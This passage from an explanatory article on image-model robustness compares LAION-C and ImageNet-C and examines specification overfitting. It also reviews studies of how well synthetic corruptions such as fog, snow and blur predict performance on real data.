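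|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EVA-G | 48.8 | 70.8 | 53.6 | 81.0 | 53.4 | 97.2 | 67.5 |
| EVA02-L | 53.6 | 78.2 | 58.2 | 76.4 | 40.6 | 93.6 | 66.8 |
| GPT-4o | 42.8 | 65.1 | 45.4 | 54.2 | 36.5 | 80.1 | 54.1 |
| ResNet-50 | 28.0 | 20.8 | 18.8 | 21.2 | 7.0 | 23.4 | 19.9 |
| Best person | 58.0 | 78.7 | 55.3 | 40.4 | 35.7 | 63.4 | 55.2 |
| Average person | 50.8 | 71.0 | 43.6 | 34.3 | 29.1 | 53.1 | 47.0 |

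The best models match or beat the best people on most distortions. Their large lead in the mean comes from geometric shapes, stickers and luminance. The best person is ahead on mosaics, and the best person and the best model are close on glitched images and vertical lines. Each participant saw only two kinds of distortion, about 300 images of each, so the margin of error on one person's score is up to about 6 points. The "best person" in the mean is a combination of different people, which makes it a demanding standard.

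The models may be more accurate without recognising the objects better. When stickers cover nearly all of a boat, a model may still identify it from the surrounding water. Li and colleagues think this is likely, and they found that people and models tend to make mistakes on different images. The agreement between their errors was at most about 0.45, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

### How much does exposure explain?

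Finding test-like images in the training data doesn't prove that they are responsible for a good score. In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) tested whether they were by removing them, though with sketches of objects rather than corruptions. From a LAION-based training set of about 201 million images, they deleted the 8.3 million that were closer to a test sketch than any ImageNet training image was, then retrained CLIP from scratch.

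Removing the closest matches from CLIP's training data lowered its accuracy on the sketches from 50.2% to 44.8%. A model trained only on ImageNet, with the same accuracy on ordinary photographs, would score about 14%, so the closest matches account for only a small part of CLIP's advantage. But many less similar sketches remained in the training data, and CLIP may still have learned from them how to recognize sketches in general. Similarly, deleting blurred dogs from a training set would leave blurred cats, from which a model could still learn to handle blur. The experiment therefore doesn't show that CLIP can handle a style it has never seen.

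### When familiarity is an advantage

A company that installs traffic cameras knows that they will produce motion blur and compressed images. A model that can handle both is more useful to the company, wherever it learned to do so. Excluding blur from training to keep the test's corruptions unfamiliar would make the product worse. *Specification Overfitting in Artificial Intelligence* (Roth, Luz de Araujo and colleagues, 2024) quotes a similar criticism from Schneider and co-workers, who objected that ImageNet-C evaluates models as if they had no prior knowledge of a corruption, even if they encounter it repeatedly, and so underestimates robustness in many applications.

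The company needs to test whether its model is ready for known conditions, so it should choose corruptions that match its cameras, train on them if that helps, and test on photographs the model has not seen. A test of generalisation to unknown conditions also needs new photographs, but its corruptions must be absent from training and unlike anything in it. Li and colleagues' model, for example, averaged about 57% accuracy on LAION-C before it was fine-tuned on its corruptions and 88% afterwards. The 57% is evidence of how the model copes with unfamiliar distortions, but the 88% shows only that it can learn the six in LAION-C.

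For a web-trained model, an ImageNet-C score is best interpreted as a measure of robustness to ordinary image defects. LAION-C is a better test of robustness to unfamiliar ones, although no fixed set can represent everything a model might encounter. The two tests produce similar rankings. Among 40 models with at least 60% accuracy on ImageNet-C, the rank correlation (Kendall's τ) was 0.66, so both tests ranked about 83% of model pairs in the same order.

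### Specification overfitting

Any measure that developers can optimise carries a similar risk. Roth and colleagues use the term specification overfitting for cases where a system improves on a specified metric but gets worse at its main task or on other metrics. Patch Gaussian on CIFAR-10 fits this definition because it improved the benchmark average but worsened performance on chromatic aberration. The problem was milder on ImageNet, where most of the gain did not carry over to the new corruptions, but the average error on them was no higher than with ordinary training.

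Roth and colleagues reviewed 74 highly cited papers from 2018 to mid-2023 that measure robustness, fairness or specific capabilities. Sixty-two of them also tried to improve the metric, and 16 of those included no analysis that could reveal specification overfitting. Only 15 of the 74 discussed how developers should or shouldn't use the metric.

Regulation could strengthen the incentive to optimise for a narrow test. Under the EU AI Act, a system that meets an official harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the requirements the standard covers. If such a standard named a fixed list of corruptions, a developer could train on that list and pass. Roth and colleagues recommend keeping some metrics out of development, much as Mintun and colleagues recommend for corruptions.

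## How well synthetic tests predict performance on real data

Testers simulate fog because collecting and labelling photographs of real fog is slow and expensive. The simulation helps someone choose a model for foggy roads only if the models that do well on it also do well in real fog. Studies that compared synthetic and real tests found anything from almost no relation to a strong one, and much of the disagreement comes from differences in how they measured robustness.

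### ImageNet models on natural distribution shifts

In the largest of these comparisons, Taori and colleagues ran 204 ImageNet models in 213 test conditions. They call a distribution shift natural if the test images are unmodified. One natural test set was ImageNetV2, which Recht and co-workers built by repeating the procedure used to create the original ImageNet test set. People do about equally well on both sets, but every standard model does worse on ImageNetV2. The synthetic tests included 38 corruptions, images redrawn in artistic styles, and PGD attacks.

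The study compared the models by effective robustness, which is how far a model's accuracy on a test exceeds what its clean accuracy predicts. Models with high effective robustness under synthetic corruption did not reliably have it on ImageNetV2, which suggests that synthetic tests are a poor substitute for natural ones. The Pearson correlation between the two was only 0.24, where 1 means the scores lie on a rising straight line and 0 means they have no linear relation. For PGD attacks, the correlation with ImageNetV2 was −0.05.

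No single corruption was a consistent predictor, though some did better than the average of all 38 corruptions. Robustness to brightness changes and Gaussian blur, for example, was more closely related to results on newly collected datasets like ImageNetV2. But models trained on brightness changes or blur did not gain much effective robustness on those datasets, so a corruption can be a fair indicator of natural robustness even if training on it does little to improve that robustness.

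The correlations are low partly because there was little variation in robustness to predict. Standard models lie almost exactly on the baseline for ImageNetV2. Among the more accurate models, the largest gains above it that Taori and colleagues single out are 2.1, 1.5 and 1.1 percentage points. The test set has 10,000 images, so an accuracy near 70% has a margin of error of about 0.9 points. Sampling error alone would keep the correlation well below 1, although testing every model on the same images reduces this effect. The result is better evidence that robustness training barely helped on ImageNetV2 than that synthetic and natural robustness are unrelated.

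### Where robustness training did transfer

Adversarially trained models did unusually well on video. For each video, Taori and colleagues measured accuracy on one frame and then on whichever nearby frame the model handled worst. Neighbouring frames look almost the same to people, so the test resembles an adversarial attack with very few perturbations to choose from. Adversarially trained models had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on one set of videos and 4.9 on another.

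The adversarially trained models had negative relative robustness, meaning they were less accurate than the same networks without the special training. For ResNet-50 models, the difference averaged −8.5 points on the first set of videos and −0.7 on the second. Adversarial training had reduced their accuracy on ordinary frames so much that they made more errors on the difficult frames too. An ordinary ResNet-50 is therefore the better choice for the first set.

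The gain was more useful on ImageNet-R, a set of paintings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet objects. One adversarially trained model had an effective robustness of 22.7 points there and a relative robustness of 5.7 points, so it was also more accurate in absolute terms. Training with DeepAugment and AugMix gave an effective robustness of 11.2 points. Both methods may discourage a model from relying on fine texture, which changes in a painting or sculpture, but Taori and colleagues did not test this explanation.

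### Larger and more varied training data

Training on much more data was the only approach that helped across several natural shifts, and it did not help reliably. The best such model cut the loss of accuracy on ImageNetV2 from 8.6 to 7.5 points. Another model trained on 300 million images had an effective robustness of −0.23 points. When Taori and colleagues trained models on as little as 1/32 of the ImageNet training set, accuracy fell but effective robustness on ImageNetV2 did not change, so the variety of images probably matters more than the number from one source.

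Later work on web-trained models such as CLIP reported much larger effective robustness on natural shifts. Shi, Carlini and Balashankar's correction for differences in training data reduces these gains but does not always eliminate them. CLIP kept most of its advantage on sketches even after Mayilvahanan and colleagues removed the closest matches from its training data. These results weaken the 2020 finding that more data brings only small gains, but they do not show that corruption tests predict natural robustness.

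### Corruption robustness and adversarial robustness

In *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?*, Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2019) studied whether the two kinds of synthetic robustness go together. They trained ResNet-18 networks to sort ImageNet photographs into five broad classes, such as birds and fish. Some networks were trained on adversarial images and one on ten common perturbations, including noise, blur and rotation. They divided each network's accuracy on altered images by its clean accuracy, so a score of 1 means no loss of accuracy.

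| Share of clean accuracy kept | Ordinary training | Trained on PGD attacks | Trained on the ten perturbations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| Blur | 0.78 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Loss of contrast | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.98 |
| Brightness | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.97 |
| Translation | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.98 |
| *Mean of all ten* | *0.85* | *0.85* | *0.97* |
| White-box PGD attack | 0.00 | 0.42 | 0.01 |

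Laugros and colleagues found that training on common perturbations gave practically no protection against a white-box attack, and that adversarial training left average robustness to the ten perturbations unchanged. They conclude that the two kinds of robustness are independent.

Adversarial training had large effects on robustness to several common perturbations, but gains on noise and blur cancelled losses on contrast, brightness and translation, so "independent" is a poor description of the middle column. Adversarial training would have looked helpful on a benchmark with more kinds of noise and blur, and harmful on one with more changes of lighting. The loss on contrast is also consistent with the poor results of the adversarially trained RobustBench models in heavy simulated fog, which lowers contrast.

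The experiment used a small network and an easy five-class task, so the exact figures may not hold for larger models. But the researchers found the same pattern with ResNet-50 and with each of the four attacks they used for training.

### Choosing corruptions that predict better

If the mix of corruptions can change the verdict on a training method, a better mix might also predict natural robustness better. Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021), in *Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, tested this with 40 corruptions. They first measured how far training on one corruption helps with another. If R is the share of clean accuracy that a network keeps, the overlap between corruptions 1 and 2 is

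$$O_{1,2}=\max\left\{0,\ \frac12\left(\frac{R_2^{(1)}-R_2^{(0)}}{R_2^{(2)}-R_2^{(0)}}+\frac{R_1^{(2)}-R_1^{(0)}}{R_1^{(1)}-R_1^{(0)}}\right)\right\}$$

The subscript gives the corruption used in testing, and the superscript gives the corruption used in training, with a superscript of 0 for ordinary training. Each fraction compares the gain from training on the other corruption with the gain from training on the tested one.

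For example, an ordinary network in the 2019 study kept 0.61 of its accuracy under defocus blur and 0.74 under motion blur. Training on defocus blur raised these to 0.98 and 0.94, and training on motion blur raised them to 0.90 and 0.99. Defocus training therefore produced 0.20/0.25 = 80% of the gain on motion blur that motion training did, and motion training produced 0.29/0.37 = 78% of the gain on defocus blur that defocus training did. The overlap between the two blurs is the mean of these percentages, 0.79.

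A clustering program then sorted the 40 corruptions into six categories with similar patterns of overlap. Five have a clear visual meaning: changes of position or shape, blurs, lighting, fine-grained artefacts such as noise, and colour. The sixth is a mixture. To check the categories, the researchers ran 21 other models on every corruption. The models' accuracy losses had an average correlation of 0.67 between corruptions in the same category and 0.10 between corruptions in different categories.

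Next, they built thousands of test sets by drawing corruptions at random from these categories. They then correlated the models' losses on these sets with the models' losses on five natural test sets. The table compares the two older benchmarks with balanced sets, which contain three corruptions from each of the six categories. ImageNet-Sketch contains drawings, and ObjectNet shows objects at unusual angles and against varied backgrounds.

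| Correlation with | Balanced sets | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-P |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-R | 0.707 | 0.565 | 0.437 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 0.725 | 0.641 | 0.511 |
| ImageNet-A | 0.729 | 0.642 | 0.561 |
| ObjectNet | 0.796 | 0.807 | 0.823 |
| ImageNetV2 | 0.785 | 0.857 | 0.920 |
| *Mean* | *0.748* | *0.702* | *0.650* |

Covering more categories mattered more than adding corruptions. Sets of six corruptions, one from each category, had a mean correlation of 0.716, slightly higher than ImageNet-C, which has 15 corruptions. Sets of six drawn from two categories averaged 0.668. Representing the categories evenly also helped. The mean for sets of 12 fell from 0.740 to 0.680 when the researchers swapped corruptions so that some categories had many more than others.

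The advantage over ImageNet-C is small and depends on the natural shift. ImageNet-C was the better predictor of performance on ImageNetV2, and Laugros and colleagues could not explain why. The estimates are also imprecise. With 21 models, a correlation of 0.75 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.47 to 0.89, and generating thousands of test sets does not narrow it. The differences between columns may be more reliable than that interval suggests, because the same models were evaluated on all the test sets, but the paper gives no interval for those differences.

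### Blur in real photographs

A synthetic test is most likely to predict performance on real data when the real shift has the same physical cause. According to Laugros and colleagues, Hendrycks and co-workers found in 2021 that robustness to synthetic blur was highly predictive of robustness to real blur. A likely reason is that robustness to one kind of blur extends to others. In the 2019 study, a network trained on any one of four synthetic blurs kept at least 89% of its clean accuracy under the other three. If synthetic blurs are this interchangeable, a simulated blur does not have to match a particular camera's blur exactly.

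### Street scenes in real weather

Weather is harder to imitate. In *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) compared synthetic and real conditions for semantic segmentation. They trained models on Cityscapes, a set of street scenes in ordinary weather, then tested them on Cityscapes images altered with ImageNet-C's 15 corruptions at severity level 3. They also tested the models on ACDC, a set of real driving photographs taken in fog, rain and snow and at night. Both tests measured the overlap between the predicted and correct areas, averaged over the classes.

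The last column below shows the squared correlation, the share of the variation in real scores that a linear fit on the synthetic scores accounts for.

| Synthetic test | Real test | Correlation | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of 15 corruptions | All of ACDC | 0.759 | 58% |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 | 75% |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 | 46% |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 | 12% |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 | 7% |

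Agnihotri and colleagues conclude from the overall figure that researchers do not need to photograph real conditions, but their own results for fog and night contradict this. They list 26 combinations of network and image encoder for Cityscapes. If these count as independent, the confidence intervals for fog and night both include zero, while the interval for snow runs from about 0.72 to 0.94.

The weak result for night is unsurprising because ImageNet-C's brightness corruption makes images lighter, while night makes them darker and adds headlights, glare and sensor noise. A darkening corruption would have been a fairer test. Synthetic fog's weakness is that it ignores depth.

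Synthetic frost, which overlays a partly transparent picture of ice on the image, predicted results in real fog better than synthetic fog did. The researchers suggest that frost and real fog may affect models similarly. The match could also be chance, since 15 corruptions and four real conditions give 60 possible pairs. Either way, a corruption's name does not reliably indicate which real condition it predicts.

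### Why the correlations differ

The three main studies each used a different measure, and the one on street scenes also had a different task and different real data.

| Study | Real test | What it correlates | Correlation with corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taori and colleagues | ImageNetV2 | Effective robustness | 0.24 |
| Laugros and colleagues | ImageNetV2 | Loss of accuracy | 0.857 (ImageNet-C) |
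| Agnihotri and colleagues | ACDC | Raw score | 0.759 |

The first two used the same real test set and many of the same corruptions, so the gap between 0.24 and 0.857 must come mainly from the measure and the choice of models. As an invented example of the measure's effect, suppose that ordinary models lose 30 points under corruption and 12 points on a new set of real photographs. A model's effective robustness is then the difference between its scores and the scores expected from those losses.

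| Model | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy under corruption (%) | Effective robustness | Accuracy on real photographs (%) | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | 60 | 33 | +3 | 47 | −1 |
| F | 70 | 37 | −3 | 61 | +3 |
| G | 80 | 47 | −3 | 65 | −3 |
| H | 90 | 63 | +3 | 79 | +1 |

The raw accuracies on the two tests have a correlation of 0.95, and both tests rank the models in the same order, but the effective robustness values have a correlation of exactly zero. The tests agree only because better models do better on everything, and clean accuracy alone would have given the same ranking.

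Laugros and colleagues measure the loss of accuracy, which removes only part of this effect because more accurate models may also lose fewer points. They say they checked that their models had comparable clean accuracy, but the models range from a ResNet-18 to a much larger network trained on far more images.

Agnihotri and colleagues did not correct for clean scores or report the correlation between clean Cityscapes scores and ACDC scores. If that correlation is also around 0.76, testing with corruptions gave them no new information about which model to choose. The models' general quality can't explain everything, though, because the same models gave correlations of 0.867 for snow and 0.349 for fog.

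The kind of shift also matters. ImageNetV2 contains new photographs of the same general kind as ImageNet's, with no extra fog or noise, so there was little reason to expect training on fog or noise to help. ACDC contains weather that some corruptions imitate, but its cameras and streets also differ from those in Cityscapes, which can lower scores in any weather. Because ACDC includes clear-day photographs, a tester could measure the drop in score from clear to foggy images within ACDC and compare it with the drop from synthetic fog.

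### Rankings and error rates

Predicting which of several models will do best is easier than predicting how often one will fail. Suppose three models make errors on 40%, 45% and 50% of images in synthetic fog, and on 15%, 18% and 22% in real fog. The synthetic test ranks the models correctly but overstates their error rates by an average of 27 percentage points. Another test might come within two points of each model's real error rate but reverse the ranking, for example by giving 20%, 21% and 22% when the real rates are 22%, 21% and 20%.

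*Benchmarking Face Recognition without Real Faces* (2026) compares synthetic face datasets with real ones using separate measures for model rankings and scores, including rank correlation and the average difference between scores. It treats the correct ranking as the minimum that a synthetic benchmark must achieve. *Failure or Drift?* (2026) takes a similar view of systems that track a camera's position while mapping its surroundings. It compares how the methods fail and how they rank in synthetic and real conditions, but does not expect their errors to be equal in both, because a small early mistake can change every later estimate.

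Models can even rank differently on synthetic and real data. *GRAPE-Bench* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested models with multiple-choice questions about driving videos, some with synthetic rain, snow, fog or darkness and others filmed in the real conditions. MiniCPM-V 4.5 beat the similarly sized Cosmos-Reason2 under all four synthetic corruptions but lost to it in all four real conditions.

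The synthetic and real tests use different videos and questions, which probably explain this reversal better than the corruptions do. Over the whole synthetic set, corruption lowered the two models' scores by almost the same amount, 9.7 and 9.8 points, and MiniCPM-V was already about 2 points ahead on the clean versions. Its lead therefore came from the source videos or the questions. In synthetic fog, the lead was only about half a point, which could easily be chance. Picking a model by its score on a synthetic test is still risky, since the choice of footage and questions can affect the result more than the simulated weather does.

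Synthetic corruptions can be useful for training even if they rank models badly. Training on the synthetic videos raised another model's accuracy on the real ones from 76.7% to 81.1%, though some of that gain may come from training on this type of question. *Towards Robust Semantic Correspondence* (2025) tested eight training methods for matching the same part of an object in two pictures. The method that did best on synthetic corruptions also did best on naturally degraded photographs, scoring 64.54 against 62.75 for ordinary training. But five of the eight methods did worse than ordinary training on the real photographs, so a developer can't assume a given augmentation will help.

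Error rates in one real condition are hard to predict even from tests in another real condition. Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026), in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, studied a detector that reports an object when its confidence exceeds a threshold. They set the threshold on photographs from clear days so that the detector would miss no more than 20% of objects on average. At night, with the same threshold, it missed 28% to 36%. Setting separate thresholds with labelled night images brought the miss rate back to 20% or less, but with 43 to 117 false alarms per image.

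If models' error rates on real daytime photographs don't match those on real night photographs, their error rates on simulated night images are unlikely to match either, unless the simulation is checked against some real night images. A tester who has synthetic and real scores for several models can fit a line that predicts real scores from synthetic ones. Such a line would be fairly informative for Agnihotri and colleagues' synthetic snow, but for their synthetic fog it would do little better than predicting the average real score for every model.

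### Does realistic weather predict better?

One remedy is to make the simulations look more real. Ruck, Vautravers and colleagues at Advai, a British company, compared ways of doing this in *Scalable Evaluation of the Realism of Synthetic Environmental Augmentations in Images* (March 2026). They added fog, rain, snow or darkness to 40 clear-day ACDC photographs, using two rule-based programs, which apply fixed image operations, and four generative image editors.

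A jury of three AI models compared each edited image with its original. A juror accepted the image if the weather was convincing and the rest of the scene had not changed. The jury accepted 94.8% of the images from the best editor, which belongs to Alibaba's Qwen family, and 26.3% of those from the better rule-based program. It accepted between 91.7% and 100% of real photographs, depending on the condition.

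The high scores for edited images call for some caution. No people took part in the judging. One juror, Gemini 2.5 Pro, accepted 99.4% of the real photographs but only 43.8% of the edited images, so it penalized flaws that the other two missed or tolerated. The test was also easier for the real photographs, because the jurors saw each one by itself and judged only the weather. An editor may also have scored well by adding heavier snow than real photographs usually show.

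Ruck and colleagues did not run any driving model on the images, so they measured the images' realism, not how well tests on them predict performance on real data. Together with Agnihotri and colleagues' correlations, their results show that more realistic images do not necessarily predict performance better.

| Condition | Rule-based images that the jury accepted | Correlation between synthetic and real scores |
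|---|---|---|
| Fog | 62% to 64% | 0.349 |
| Snow | 3% to at most 19% | 0.867 |
| Night | 13% to 16% | 0.270 |

Rule-based fog looked the most real and snow the least, yet snow was the best predictor and synthetic fog was a weak one. The two studies used different software, and three conditions are far too few to establish a general pattern. But Agnihotri and colleagues say their own synthetic snow looks unlike real snow, so at least in that case an unrealistic corruption predicted well.

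To rank models correctly, a corruption only has to be hard for the same models as the real condition. Crude white flecks may achieve this if they hide the same details as snow, while a realistic light mist may not if every model copes with it. An image that looks realistic to people may also differ from a real one in fine texture that they don't notice but a network reacts to. Hasan and Peng calibrate rain and snow by contrast, saturation and brightness, which doesn't rule out such differences. LAION-C's distortions, at the other extreme, don't imitate weather at all.

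Realistic editing can also damage the test by changing the scene itself. If the editor removes a pedestrian while removing the sunshine, the original label no longer fits. A changed scene was the jury's only complaint in two thirds of its rejections of the Qwen editor's images and about three quarters of its rejections of OpenAI's. These make up roughly 3% and 10% of all verdicts on the two editors' images. Rule-based programs hardly ever have this problem.

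### From recorded datasets to systems in use

ACDC and the other driving datasets contain real images, but researchers chose and labelled them for testing, so they are not records of what a deployed system got wrong. Such records are hard to compile because, as Taylor and colleagues point out, a running system does not log an error when it misses an object. To find a cyclist that a detector overlooked in fog, someone has to sample and label the footage afterwards, including the stretches in which the system reported nothing.

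Deployment can also bring problems that no corruption test includes. Taori and colleagues cite the case of researchers who took a neural network for detecting diabetic eye disease out of the laboratory. According to the account they quote, the network's accuracy in the laboratory does not show "how the AI will perform in the chaos" of real use.

A company with its own cameras can check a synthetic test by running several models on both simulated fog and a labelled sample of its own foggy footage. It should also measure the models' accuracy on clean images, to see whether accuracy in simulated fog is a better predictor of real performance. The check needs enough models, because with ten, a measured correlation of 0.8 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.34 to 0.95, and labelling more images would not narrow it much.
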